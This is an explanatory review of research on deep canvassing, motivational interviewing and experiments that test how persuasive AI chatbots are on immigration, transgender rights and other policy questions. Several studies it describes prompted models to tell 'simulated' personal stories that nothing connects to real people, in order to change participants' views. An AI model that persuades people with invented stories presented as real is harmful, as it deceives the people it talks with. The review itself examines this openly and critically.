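# Can conversational AI reproduce the lasting attitude change that comes from nonjudgmental listening?

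## Deep canvassing, motivational interviewing and AI dialogue

Deep canvassing is a method of political persuasion in which a campaigner, usually on a doorstep, asks a stranger for their view on a contested issue, listens without judging, and trades personal stories with them about it. The conversation lasts about ten minutes. Motivational interviewing (MI) is an older counselling method that relies on much the same kind of listening. The counsellor draws out a client's own reasons for changing a habit, such as heavy drinking, and does not argue for the change. Deep canvassing attracted researchers' attention because its effects can last. In field experiments, voters still held different attitudes months after a single conversation, whereas the effects of most political messages fade within days or weeks.

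Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude can also ask open questions and respond attentively, and can do so with many people at once. Researchers do not yet agree whether these conversations can change attitudes in the same way, or for as long, as conversations with people. The answer matters to people who campaign against prejudice and equally to those who worry about manipulation, since a conversation that lowers someone's defences could also serve a bad cause.

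### A conversation at the door

Canvassers at the Leadership LAB, a project of the Los Angeles LGBT Center, developed deep canvassing after California voters banned same-sex marriage in 2008 by passing Proposition 8. *Deep Canvassing Primer*, an April 2016 guide for campaigners by Fleischer, Keating and colleagues, contrasts it with ordinary canvassing, in which the campaigner hurries through a script in under thirty seconds and tells the voter what to think. In a deep canvass, the voter does most of the talking.

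Scripts differ from issue to issue. A good example is the one that three community organisations used in Tennessee and California in 2018 to talk about unauthorized immigrants. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, describe it in detail. (Exclusionary attitudes are prejudice against a group, or opposition to policies that would help it.)

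The canvasser knocks unannounced, checks the voter's name, brings up the policy and asks where the voter stands, commonly on a scale from 0 to 10. Fleischer and colleagues explain that the wide scale lets a person who would answer "no" to a yes-or-no question say "3" instead, and so admit to a little sympathy for the other side. The canvasser then asks why the voter chose that number and which considerations the voter sees on each side.

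During these follow-up questions, the canvasser shows interest in whatever the voter says and expresses no negative judgment, even when the voter is hostile to immigrants. Kalla and Broockman's reason for this is that people resist persuasion partly to protect their self-image, because giving way means admitting that they were wrong, and perhaps that others can manipulate them. Giving way is easier when the listener does not judge. Psychologists use the term "high-quality listening" when the speaker perceives the listening as attentive, understanding and nonjudgmental.

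Next, the canvasser and the voter exchange stories. The canvasser asks whether the voter knows any immigrants, and talks about an immigrant the canvasser knows, or about their own life if they are one. Hearing about the experience of someone from another group is called perspective-getting. The canvasser then asks about a time when the voter really needed compassion and someone showed it. The voter's story may have nothing to do with immigration. It is meant to prompt perspective-taking, which means imagining another person's situation, in this case by drawing on a similar experience of one's own.

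The teams arrived at the compassion question by trial and error. They went through 25 versions of the script and had less success asking voters about feeling like an outsider, being afraid or getting a second chance, according to the Immigration Strategic Messaging Project's *Deep Canvass, Deep Change* (2019). Canvassers also tell their own story, mainly to put the voter at ease. Fleischer and colleagues call it a common misconception that the canvasser's story is the main ingredient.

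After the stories, the canvasser returns to the issue and asks what the voter makes of the stories, hoping the voter will say something that goes against their opening answer. Attitude change that comes from reasons people produce themselves is called self-persuasion, and the 2018 canvassers reported seeing a good deal of it. But at this stage they also corrected common misconceptions and explained why they supported the policy.

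*Building a Bigger We* (2020), from the People's Action Institute, sets out step by step a later script about including immigrants in public healthcare. Canvassers point out contradictions in what the voter has told them, and they wait to answer the voter's objections until the two have built some rapport, so that the answers do not feel like an attack. Deep canvassing therefore contains a fair amount of ordinary argument, though it comes late in the conversation. This matters when comparing canvassers with AI systems, because a lasting effect of the whole conversation is not necessarily an effect of the listening.

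Finally, the canvasser asks for the voter's opinion again, and whether and why the conversation changed it. Kalla and Broockman expected that saying a change aloud would help voters remember it, but they never tested the script without this step, so its effect is unknown. In the 2018 campaign, about 70 percent of the voters canvassers reached with the full script completed the conversation, which lasted 11 minutes on average.

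### The retracted study and the one that replaced it

The study that first made these conversations famous rested on data that Michael LaCour, then a doctoral student at UCLA, never substantiated. He and Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia University, published the experiment in *Science* in December 2014. *When contact changes minds* (LaCour and Green, 2014) reported that 41 canvassers had talked with 972 voters about same-sex marriage. According to the paper, gay and straight canvassers both produced large effects at first, but only the gay canvassers' effects persisted.

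David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students at Berkeley, admired the result and wanted to extend it. They launched a pilot in May 2015 and got a much lower response rate than the 12 percent LaCour and Green had reported. When they contacted the survey firm they believed had done the original work, it told them it wasn't familiar with the project. They went back to the data LaCour had posted online and brought in Peter Aronow, a statistician at Yale.

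Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015), in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*, found eight problems with the study. The most damaging concerned the "feeling thermometer", a question on which people rate their warmth towards a group from 0 to 100. LaCour had supposedly recruited voters in Los Angeles County, yet statistical tests could not tell their first answers from those in a 2012 national survey. The later answers looked like the first ones with random noise from a bell curve added, and none of the thousands of respondents departed meaningfully from that pattern. In real surveys, by contrast, answers cluster at round values such as 50, and people rate the same group differently from one month to the next.

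Green asked *Science* to withdraw the paper, and the journal did so on 28 May 2015. The main reasons McNutt (2015) gave in *Editorial retraction* were that LaCour had misrepresented the payments to survey respondents and had named funders who had not funded the work. He had also failed to produce the original survey data. LaCour did not agree to the retraction and published a defence. His three critics replied that nothing in it meaningfully addressed their concerns, according to iMediaEthics' *Mike LaCour responds to Fabrication Claims against Same-Sex Marriage Study*. Green, who had worked only from the files that LaCour posted, has called his failure to check the underlying data a serious mistake (quoted in Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study*, 2025).

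In an interview for Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016), Kalla and Broockman said the retraction left the hypothesis unproven but did not disprove it. They could test it because they had come across the irregularities while preparing their own canvassing experiment.

That experiment was in Miami, where the county had just passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination and local activists feared a backlash. Broockman and Kalla (2016) invited 68,378 registered voters by post to complete a series of online opinion surveys. The 1,825 who completed the first survey had no reason to connect it with canvassing, because it came from a university and covered dozens of other subjects. The researchers then randomly assigned each household to one of two conversations. In one, canvassers discussed transgender people, asked voters about a time when others had judged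 them for being different, and encouraged them to see a parallel. In the other, canvassers talked about recycling.

The recycling talk is a placebo conversation. Canvassers knocked on every door in the same way, so the researchers could compare people who answered and heard about transgender people with people who answered and heard about recycling. This addresses a problem in all door-to-door research, which is that most people on a canvasser's list never come to the door. If the researchers had compared everyone on the list with people nobody visited, the many unreached voters would have made any effect hard to detect. Counting only the voters who answered would have meant comparing people who open their doors with the general public. In all, 501 voters answered and heard one of the two talks, which were given by 56 canvassers, 15 of them transgender.

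Follow-up surveys began three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months after the visit. In each, the voters who had talked about transgender people were more accepting than the recycling group. The gap on the feeling thermometer was about 10 points, somewhat more than the 8.5-point rise in Americans' average warmth towards gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. Both transgender and other canvassers succeeded, which differs from what LaCour and Green had claimed about gay and straight canvassers.

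The evidence on support for the law itself is weaker. The two groups did not differ at three days or at three weeks. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group did not know the word "transgender", recorded that suspicion in a public plan, and added a definition to the question from the sixth week on. The groups then differed by 0.36 points on a scale from −3 to +3.

The same six-week survey included a counter-argument test. Each participant watched one of three real campaign advertisements attacking laws of this kind, then answered the question about the law again. Support fell in both groups, but the gap between them stayed at 0.40 points. By three months the effect of the advertisement had worn off, and a gap of 0.30 points remained. Both gaps are statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the expected direction, and would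 narrowly miss the usual threshold on a two-sided test. The evidence for the drop in prejudice is much stronger than the evidence that support for the law withstands attack.

After the LaCour affair, readers had reason to ask whether this survey had happened. Gabriel Lenz, one of the researchers' former professors at Berkeley, independently verified that it had, and the researchers published their data and code. Kalla told Retraction Watch in 2025 that he and Broockman had since run at least nine or ten replications in various forms. Broockman and Kalla acknowledged that the Miami experiment could not establish which part of the conversation changed attitudes. Later experiments have tried to separate the effect of the stories from that of the listening.

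### Motivational interviewing

William Miller and Stephen Rollnick began developing motivational interviewing (MI) in the 1980s, working with people who wanted help with alcohol and other drugs. Miller and Rollnick (2023), in *The Mind and Heart When Helping*, define it as "a particular way of talking with people about change and growth", meant to strengthen their own motivation and commitment. The counsellor listens for change talk, meaning the client's statements in favour of change, and asks questions that bring out more of it. One common technique, like the canvasser's, starts with a number. The counsellor asks how important the change is to the client, from 0 to 10. If the client says 5, the counsellor asks why they did not choose 3 or 4, and the client answers by making the case for changing. The idea, according to the article *Motivational Interviewing*, is that people are more likely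 to accept and act on opinions they voice themselves. More than 2,000 controlled trials have now included MI, in fields from dentistry to prisons.

Deep canvassing and MI share much of their technique, but they differ in whose purposes they serve. MI concerns the client's own behaviour, and the client's interest is supposed to come first. Miller and Rollnick insist that MI is not about getting people to do what the practitioner wants, and that a helper who sets out to persuade is no longer practising it. In an earlier article, *Ten things that motivational interviewing is not*, they also denied that the method is a way of tricking people. A canvasser knocks on the door of someone who has not asked for help, and has decided beforehand which answer would be better. The canvasser hopes to change that person's support for a cause that would mostly benefit other people.

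So a canvasser may sound like an MI counsellor for minutes at a time without doing what Miller and Rollnick would call MI. They acknowledge that people have used some MI skills for self-serving ends. An AI system instructed to listen warmly and raise support for a policy is in the same position as the canvasser, even if its questions resemble a counsellor's.

### A typical AI dialogue experiment

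The AI systems discussed here are large language models, which generate text in reply to text. Most experiments on how well they persuade people follow the same pattern. Participants sign up online, usually for pay, and rate their agreement with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchange typed messages with a model for several minutes. The researchers have given the model a prompt, a set of instructions that participants do not see, telling it which position to promote and how. One prompt may call for facts and arguments, another for stories, and a third for open questions and nonjudgmental replies. The researchers assign participants to prompts at random. A control group either talks with the model about an unrelated subject, as a placebo, or has no conversation at all. Everyone then rates the statement again, and in some studies the researchers invite participants back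 for another survey weeks later.

This design is cheap and easy to control. Researchers can change one instruction and leave the rest alone, whereas a canvassing team needs weeks to practice a new script. Researchers also have a complete transcript of every conversation. But the result is specific to the model and prompt tested, and a newer model may do better or worse.

Two differences from the Miami design also make direct comparison difficult. Participants in an AI study usually answer the same question before and after the conversation in a single sitting, so some may guess what answer the researchers hope for and give it. In Miami, participants had no reason to connect the survey with the visit. The first measurement in an AI study also typically comes within minutes, while the first Miami survey came three days later, when any very short-lived effect would already have disappeared.

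### How researchers measure the change

An invented example shows the three measures that matter most. Suppose 400 people rate from 0 to 100 how far they agree that their city should build a tram line. Half discuss the tram with a model and the other half discuss cooking. Afterwards the tram group averages 56 and the cooking group 50, so the effect is 6 percentage points (pp). The standardised effect, written *d*, is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. If that standard deviation is 24, *d* is 6 / 24 = 0.25. A month later the same people answer again, and the gap has shrunk to 3 points. The retained share is the later effect divided by the immediate one, 3 / 6, or 50 percent.

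A percentage point here is a distance on the scale. An effect of 6 points may mean that everyone moved by 6, or that one person in ten moved by 60 and the others didn't move. Campaign organisations often use a different measure, such as the People's Action Institute's reported count of around 8 new supporters for every 100 conversations.

The standardised effect is useful because canvassing researchers tend to combine many survey questions into one index with no natural 0-to-100 scale. It also lets us compare the Miami result with those of other experiments. Kalla and Broockman later restated the Miami result as *d* = 0.16 among everyone who identified themselves at the door, including those who soon closed it, and 0.22 among voters who at least gave their first opinion. They got 0.22 by dividing 0.16 by the share of people who reached that point, a little under three quarters, assuming that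 the visit had no effect on the rest. In their own three experiments, in which canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters, the full conversations produced effects of between 0.04 and 0.08 among everyone who answered the door or the telephone. On the invented tram scale, 0.08 would be about 2 points. These shifts are small, and the case for deep canvassing depends on them lasting for months.

The retained share needs the most care of the three. Both of its parts have sampling error, so when the immediate effect is small, chance alone can push the ratio far up or down. The ratio can also be too high if people who disliked the conversation skip the later survey, so it is best to calculate it from the same respondents at both times. A share measured from day three, as it must be for the Miami experiment, will be higher than one measured from the end of the conversation if much of the effect fades in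 between.

### Three views of what AI can do

One view is that an AI system, given a suitable prompt, can draw out a person's experiences and reasons much as a canvasser does, and that this produces lasting change. Another is that AI does persuade people, but by supplying information, and that listening adds little. A third is that the effect lasts only if the listener is human, because the listener's acceptance means something to the speaker when the listener has taken the trouble to come.

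## The case that an AI can hold the canvasser's conversation

People who expect deep canvassing to work through an AI can point out that many of the canvassers were beginners. Neither the seven organisations in Kalla and Broockman's three experiments nor their canvassers had held conversations of this kind before. The groups in the 2018 immigration campaign prepared for about two months. Anyone can give a language model the same script, and it will put the compassion question to thousands of people in the same way, without tiring or taking offence.

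Kalla and Broockman also tested conversations without several of the things that a machine lacks. Phone calls about transgender people had an effect of *d* = 0.08 among those who at least gave their first opinion, compared with 0.10 for doorstep conversations. In the immigration campaign, canvassers who were not immigrants also changed attitudes. In one version of the doorstep conversation about transgender people, canvassers were supposed to neither tell nor ask for personal stories. They showed the voter a video in which a transgender woman whom neither of them knew described how a restaurant manager had tried to make her use the men's toilet, and then discussed it with the voter without judging. This worked about as well as the version in which canvasser and voter also exchanged stories, although the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference.

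So a canvasser doesn't need to be seen, belong to the group, or have a relevant life story. But a person did the talking in all of these experiments, so we can't tell from the results whether the canvasser has to be human.

The other half of the argument is cost. A practitioner interviewed in The Campaign Workshop's *7 Questions on Deep Canvassing* estimates that an organisation may need six months or more to learn the method and to recruit and train volunteers. Volunteers then complete about five conversations in a two-hour shift, so 10,000 conversations take 2,000 shifts. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, put the cost of a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o at around $0.15, or $1,500 for 10,000. That is mainly the fee for using the model, and it leaves out the cost of finding people willing to talk, which is much of what canvassers do door to door.

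However, people may be more willing to talk to a machine. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked 608 American Democrats and Republicans to choose between talking about immigration for three minutes with a representative of the other party, either a live human or an AI, and reflecting on their own death for some number of minutes. The researchers adjusted that number until the participant had no preference. It came to 9.65 minutes for the human and 5.06 for the AI. A voter who would refuse to talk to a canvasser might therefore agree to talk to a chatbot.

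### A conversation about undocumented immigrants

Several teams have built chatbots based on the canvassing research, and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes one example. The best evidence that the method transfers directly to AI comes from Costello, Pennycook and colleagues, in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*. In 2024 they randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to one of two conversations led by a language model, either a deep canvass about undocumented immigrants or a conversation with the same structure about the participant's smartphone preferences.

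Immediately afterwards, the immigration group showed less prejudice than the smartphone group (*d* = −0.12) and more support for policies that favour immigrants (*d* = 0.14). Each effect would be about 3 points on the invented tram scale. The difference in prejudice was still detectable five weeks later. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep canvassing using AI*, reported slightly larger effects and ended with the method's "potential to change minds at scale". The latest version concludes only that a suitably prompted model can "simulate key elements of deep canvassing" and produce measurable change, which is closer to what the experiment can support.

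The smartphone chat is a good placebo because it rules out the novelty of the chat and the pleasure of being asked as causes of the difference between the groups. But the desired answers are still easier to guess for people who have just talked about immigrants than for people who have talked about phones.

These effects look very similar to the canvassers'. In 2018, the full doorstep conversation about the same group had an effect of 0.12 among voters who at least gave their first opinion. But that figure comes from surveys taken days to months after the visit, while the AI's figures come from the end of the chat, so the canvassers' initial effect may well have been larger.

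Costello and colleagues also coded the transcripts, with help from a language model, to see which kinds of exchange were associated with the most change. The sequence that best predicted change on both outcomes began with the AI asking about the participant's experience with immigration. The participant said they had none, and the AI then told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges that only conveyed information did not predict change.

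We can't conclude that stories change minds and facts don't, because the researchers did not decide at random who would hear a story. The sequence depends on the participant saying that they have no experience of immigration, so the people who went through it differed from the others in their background as well as in the conversation they had. People who have had little to do with immigrants may hold less firm opinions about them, and might have moved just as far after reading a leaflet.

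The finding about information has the opposite problem. If the model produced facts mainly when participants objected, the conversations with the most information would be those with the most stubborn participants, and facts would look useless even if they had helped. Comparison with the smartphone group can't rule this out, because nobody in that group heard about immigrants. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to take participants who had just given the same answer and randomly instruct the model to tell them the story or leave it out.

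Even taken at face value, Costello and colleagues' most effective sequence falls slightly short of what canvassers aim for. They try to get the voter to tell a story, and 77 percent of the voters they reached with the full script in 2018 did so. In Costello and colleagues' sequence, the participant has no story about immigration to offer, and the AI supplies one. This is perspective-getting, and it requires less of the participant than recalling a time when someone showed them compassion.

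### GPT-4o on transgender rights

Crabtree and colleagues gave their model a more openly persuasive task. In November 2024 they randomised 2,877 American adults, assigning 1,430 to have about six exchanges with GPT-4o and 1,447 to have no conversation. Everyone had first filled in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight a person gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity when judging right and wrong. The model received each participant's answers.

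Its prompt told it to act as an expert persuader whose goal was to increase support for transgender rights. The steps followed an arc inspired by deep canvassing:

1. Make contact and find out what the participant values.
2. Affirm those values.
3. Build understanding through shared values or simulated personal stories.
4. Make the case for transgender rights in terms of the participant's own moral priorities, for instance by linking fairness to protection from discrimination.
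5. Restate the main points and suggest something the participant could do.

If the participant disagreed, the model was supposed to avoid arguing and look for common ground. *Can AI Reduce Prejudice at Scale?* (2024), a first draft of the study, adds that the prompt encouraged the model to ask about experience, such as whether the participant knew a transgender person. The researchers also delayed the model's replies slightly to imitate human typing.

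GPT-4o kept to the required tone. In one example, a participant said they wouldn't hire a transgender person, and the model replied that it appreciated their candour and went on to talk about dignity at work. The immediate effects were positive on every outcome:

| Outcome | Effect across the main analyses | Worst-case lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards transgender people (0–100) | 3.9 to 5.2 points | −2.0 points |
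| Agreement with statements on transgender rights | 0.09 to 0.13 standard deviations | −0.14 |
| Intention to act, such as signing a petition | 0.23 to 0.28 standard deviations | 0.07 |
| Index combining all three | 0.22 to 0.29 standard deviations | −0.05 |

The last column is there because of dropout. In the group assigned to talk with GPT-4o, 12.2 percent left before answering the final questions, compared with 1.5 percent of the group that had no conversation. The people most likely to abandon a chat in favour of transgender rights are presumably those who dislike the subject. Once they leave, the remaining participants will look more sympathetic than the control group even if the chat changed nobody's mind.

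Crabtree and colleagues had measured everyone's warmth beforehand, so they could correct for part of the bias from uneven dropout. The correction reduces the raw difference in warmth by about a fifth, as one would expect if cooler participants had left. The lower bound is a much harsher test. It assumes that the surplus people who finished in the control group, about 11 percent of that group, were its least sympathetic members, and removes them before comparing the groups. Only the effect on intentions survives this test. This worst case is unlikely, and the negative bounds are not evidence that the chat backfired, but they do mean that the size of the effect on attitudes depends on assumptions about the people who dropped out.

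Canvassing experiments are less prone to this problem. A voter who shuts the door on a canvasser can still answer the next survey, because it appears unrelated to the visit. GPT-4o's conversation took place within the survey, so a participant who quit the conversation was likely to quit the survey too.

The effect on intentions has the strongest statistical support, but it too has a weakness. The researchers prompted the model to end by suggesting action, then surveyed participants on how likely they were to act. In one conversation printed in full, the model asks whether the participant might be interested in contacting lawmakers or joining an advocacy group, and the participant says yes. Someone who has just agreed to that would find it awkward to say in the survey that they're unlikely to sign a petition.

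Another difficulty is that the control group talked to no one. Crabtree and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a campaign wants to know what a conversation achieves compared with doing nothing. But any friendly chat might have put people in a more generous mood. Lira Luttges and colleagues have some evidence against that explanation. In one experiment, some Democrats chatted with an AI about cats and dogs while others played Space Invaders. Afterwards the two groups rated Republicans almost identically, at 17.0 and 17.1 out of 100. A pleasant chat with an AI apparently doesn't, by itself, make people warmer towards a group they dislike. Participants may still have guessed which answer was wanted, and this problem is worse here than in the smartphone experiment because the model argued openly for one side.

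The model also did not tailor its arguments as closely as the design intended. Fairness was its leading theme in about nine out of ten conversations, whatever the participant cared about most. Its two main themes both matched the participant's top two values in 36 percent of conversations, and neither matched in 16 percent. Participants whose values it matched better became warmer immediately afterwards, but this is a correlation within the treated group and has the same weakness as Costello and colleagues' finding about stories. The effects had mostly faded a week after the conversation.

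### A canvassing script on social media

In both of those systems, a language model composes the replies. Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, tested an agent that is closer to an automated script. It chats with people over social media about prejudice against transgender people, detects which topic has come up, and sends a relevant message from a set written in advance. The scripts are based on those that transgender people's allies used in the original canvassing study. Some messages give information and others describe a third person's experience, and the agent encourages the respondent to take that person's perspective.

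This makes it a fairly direct test of the claim that the method is contained in the script. Offer-Westort and colleagues call in-person canvassing the gold standard and use it as their benchmark, but they argue that a fraction of its effect would be enough if the agent can reach many more people at a lower cost. An agent a quarter as effective as the Miami canvassers would produce the same total change by talking to four times as many people, if the change lasted as long.

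The agent's estimated effects were positive and statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups and reweighted the sample. But dropout rates again differed between the groups, and under worst-case assumptions about the people who left, the range of possible effects included zero. In two of the three attempts to automate the canvasser's conversation, it is therefore unclear whether attitudes changed or the people whose attitudes were hardest to change dropped out. The experiment with the smartphone control provides the strongest evidence of the three on this question, and its effects are small.

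### Where the stories come from

A canvasser can talk about an immigrant friend from personal experience, but a language model has none, so each team had to get its stories from somewhere else.

Offer-Westort and colleagues wrote the agent's stories beforehand, in the third person. An organisation that works this way can check every story before anyone hears it and can ask the people described for permission. But the agent has something fitting to say only when the conversation turns to a topic the scriptwriters foresaw.

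Crabtree and colleagues left more to the model. They call the personal stories in its prompt "simulated". In one example, a participant says the only thing that would make a difference to them is knowing a transgender person. The model talks about families in general and then about a mother who grew closer to her transgender son by supporting him. The story suits the participant well, but nothing in the conversation connects this mother to a real family. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, too, the AI told a concrete story about an immigrant when the participant had no experience to draw on. In both studies, the AI passed on experiences that were, or appeared to be, someone else's, and did not need a biography of its own.

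Another approach is to have the model play the outsider. Lira Luttges and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as a typical member of the other party, and gave it no script. In the experiment with Space Invaders, Democrats who talked to the simulated Republican for ten minutes rated Republicans at 29.2, about 12 points higher than the other two groups did. The conversations worked more by informing people than by being friendly, and most of the added warmth was gone within a week.

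But the imitation was inaccurate. On a five-point scale of concern for the environment when shopping, real Republicans averaged 3.73, while the model playing a Republican scored 3.08. The model also overstated Democrats' concern. Democrats still learned something about Republicans, because their own guesses were further off than the model's answers. The researchers could check those answers against a survey, but nobody has a survey that would show whether an invented story about an immigrant is typical, or even plausible.

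The best reason to think that a borrowed story can work is the video of the woman in the restaurant. Attitudes changed even though neither the canvasser nor the voter knew her. But she was a real person whom the voter could see, and the canvasser holding the phone had chosen to show her. A few lines of text from a chatbot have neither a visible person nor a canvasser behind them. Whether or not an invented story is manipulative, it may persuade less if the listener starts to wonder whether it happened.

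### Whether this is still deep canvassing

Practitioners could reasonably object that none of these systems does deep canvassing. The Immigration Strategic Messaging Project describes the method as centred on "two-way, vulnerable story-sharing", and a model risks nothing by telling a story. If vulnerability is part of the definition, an AI cannot deep canvass, even when it changes people's attitudes.

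We can't tell from the definition whether the vulnerability is what changes minds, though. When Kalla and Broockman's canvassers relied on the video, they told their own story in only 19 percent of conversations, and voters did so in 12 percent. In the fuller version, the shares were 85 and 69 percent. The average effect among everyone who answered the door was 0.08 in both versions. This suggests that much of the personal disclosure can be dropped without weakening the effect much.

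The objection is more serious when it concerns argument. Human canvassers argue too, but they wait longer than GPT-4o did. In the conversation that Crabtree and colleagues print in full, the participant says that they know a few transgender people, felt uncomfortable with them at first and became comfortable over time. A canvasser would ask what had changed, because people are supposed to persuade themselves by reflecting on this kind of experience. GPT-4o replied that this was great to hear, observed that the participant valued compassion, and asked whether transgender people should be treated with respect and fairness, a question with one obvious answer. It then moved on to bathroom policy and never came back to the participant's experience.

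A conversation like that shares the canvasser's manner but is mostly advocacy. When Kalla and Broockman's canvassers kept the arguments about immigration but dropped the exchange of stories, they had almost no effect (*d* = 0.02). If GPT-4o did change attitudes with so little listening, it probably did so in a different way than the canvassers did. But the first survey came four days after the canvassers' visit, so their arguments may also have changed attitudes at first, with the effect fading before the survey.

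## The case that AI persuades by supplying information

If GPT-4o did change attitudes towards transgender people while listening so little, the most likely cause is what it wrote. A language model can give reasons for or against almost any policy within seconds, and some participants will not have seen them before. On this view, a chatbot that spends the conversation asking open questions gives up its main advantage over a person.

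Supporters of this view have to explain why Kalla and Broockman's canvassers had almost no effect when they argued about immigration without exchanging stories. They can reply that a canvasser may remember only two or three facts, whereas a model can produce twenty and fit them to whatever the voter has just said.

### Eight instructions for the same models

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on the question. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults took part in three experiments. Most of them talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Most of the control group had a placebo conversation about a topic such as cats or smartphones.

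The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions at random. The simplest said only to be as persuasive as possible, and it is the baseline for the other seven. The researchers also used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation (its claim density). A figure for hospital waiting times would count as a claim because someone could look it up, unlike a remark that patients deserve better. On a sample of 198 messages, GPT-4o's counts closely matched those of two professional fact-checkers.

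| Instruction to the model | Effect relative to the plain instruction, all experiments | Same, third experiment only | Claims per conversation, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information: lead with new facts and evidence | +2.29 pp | +2.81 pp | 21.8 |
| Mixture: choose freely among the strategies | +1.37 pp | +1.87 pp | 12.4 |
| Debate: combine many arguments and rebut objections | +1.26 pp | +1.16 pp | 12.8 |
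| Norms: show that other people agree | +0.04 pp | −0.91 pp | 12.0 |
| Storytelling: use personal stories | −0.02 pp | −0.80 pp | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing: appeal to the person's own values | −0.78 pp | −1.82 pp | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing: listen first, then argue | −1.53 pp | −3.47 pp | 2.4 |
| Plain: be as persuasive as you can | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |

Models instructed to supply information moved opinion by 10.6 points relative to the control group, compared with 8.3 points for models given a plain instruction with no strategy. Models instructed to use deep canvassing had the smallest effect, at roughly 7 points.

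Canvassing's deficit varied across the four rounds of conversations. In two of them it was about 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. It was largest in the third experiment, which used two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. These were the strongest models available to the researchers, and they could give far more facts in a conversation when told to. Models that can supply more facts may lose more persuasive effect when they withhold them.

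Giving the models background on the participant raised the effect by only 0.43 points on average. Some models received the participant's first rating and written reasons, and others also received details such as age, education and party. Canvassers put a lot of effort into finding out what a voter thinks, but here that knowledge added much less than supplying facts did. However, the models without this background still had access to whatever the participant typed during the chat.

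### What the canvassing instruction left out

Hackenburg and colleagues print their full instructions to the model in the *Science* version of their study. For deep canvassing, they told the model to ask open questions, reflect back what it heard and make the user feel understood. Once it had grasped the user's view, it was to start offering evidence, facts or anecdotes. Human canvassers follow the same order, saving their arguments for later.

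The main thing missing from the listening instruction is the exchange of stories. It included nothing like the question about a time when someone showed the voter compassion. The storytelling instruction came closer, telling the model to open with a story about someone it had supposedly spoken to online and to invite the user's own experiences. So the experiments tested listening and storytelling mostly apart, and neither beat the plain instruction. Only the mixture let a model combine them, and it also let the model argue from facts. This is a serious gap, given what happened when Kalla and Broockman's canvassers left the stories out.

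Models given the canvassing instruction also did little of the arguing that was supposed to follow the listening, making between 0.9 and 2.5 claims per conversation, depending on the round. People didn't seem to be leaving early, since participants in the first experiment sent about one more message to a canvassing model than to one with the information instruction. The models seem to have spent the conversation listening. A model that listened for five minutes and then gave its fifteen best facts might have done better than either kind.

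The choice of issues matters too. The ten issues in the first round included high-speed rail, tax breaks for private schools and live facial recognition. Many people have no settled view on these issues and can easily learn something new about them, and a personal memory seems unlikely to change someone's mind about the top rate of income tax. Immigration and asylum were also included and are closer to deep canvassing's usual subjects, but participants rated policies, not their feelings towards immigrants.

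Hackenburg and colleagues write that these psychological strategies were weaker as the tested models carried them out, but that their results do not show the strategies to be weaker in general. They suggest that people may find an AI less empathic than a person.

### How much the number of claims explains

The information instruction was the most persuasive, and instructions that produced more claims generally persuaded more. For each round, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the average number of claims under each of the eight instructions with participants' average opinion afterwards. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. In the third experiment, the information instruction produced 19.4 more claims than the canvassing one. At 0.30 points per claim, the expected gap in persuasion was 5.8 points, and the actual gap was 6.3.

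Across all combinations of model, training and instruction, claim density accounted for 44 percent of the explainable variation in persuasion. Among models with only their developers' training, it accounted for 75 percent. Across the eight instructions, claim density and persuasion had a correlation of 0.77. The interval for that estimate is 0.09 to 0.99, so the relationship could be weak or nearly perfect.

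One result in the table doesn't fit this pattern. In the third experiment, models that appealed to social norms made almost three times as many claims as models with the plain instruction. At 0.30 points per claim, they should have been 2.3 points more persuasive, but they were 0.9 points less persuasive. Presumably a statistic about how many neighbours support a policy is a worse reason to support it than a statistic about what the policy does. If so, the kind of claim matters as well as the number.

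The number of claims also doesn't explain most of the effect of these conversations. At 0.30 points per claim, the few claims the canvassing models made would account for less than one point of an effect of roughly seven. The rest must come from something else, such as arguments that contain nothing to look up, the experience of the conversation, or participants' guesses about the answer the researchers wanted. Claim density explains differences in persuasiveness between AI conversations better than it explains why they persuade at all.

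The number of claims may also not explain all of the 0.30 points, because the researchers assigned the instruction at random but not the number of claims. An instruction to lead with evidence changes a message's tone, length and order along with its facts, and any of these changes could account for part of the effect.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

If persuasion depends on facts, a well-informed AI should be more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this between October 2025 and May 2026 in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Participants in the UK discussed one of ten policies by typed message with either a person or an AI, without being told which. The AI was one of several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and always had the information instruction. Control participants chatted with an AI about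 a nonpolitical topic.

The researchers recruited three groups of strong human opponents. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and kept roughly the best tenth. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the ten policies, and paid them to research the policies in advance. They also hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and gave them a week's notice of the topics. The best performers in each group could win up to £1,000.

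| Human persuaders | Their effect relative to the control group | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| The best from the tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
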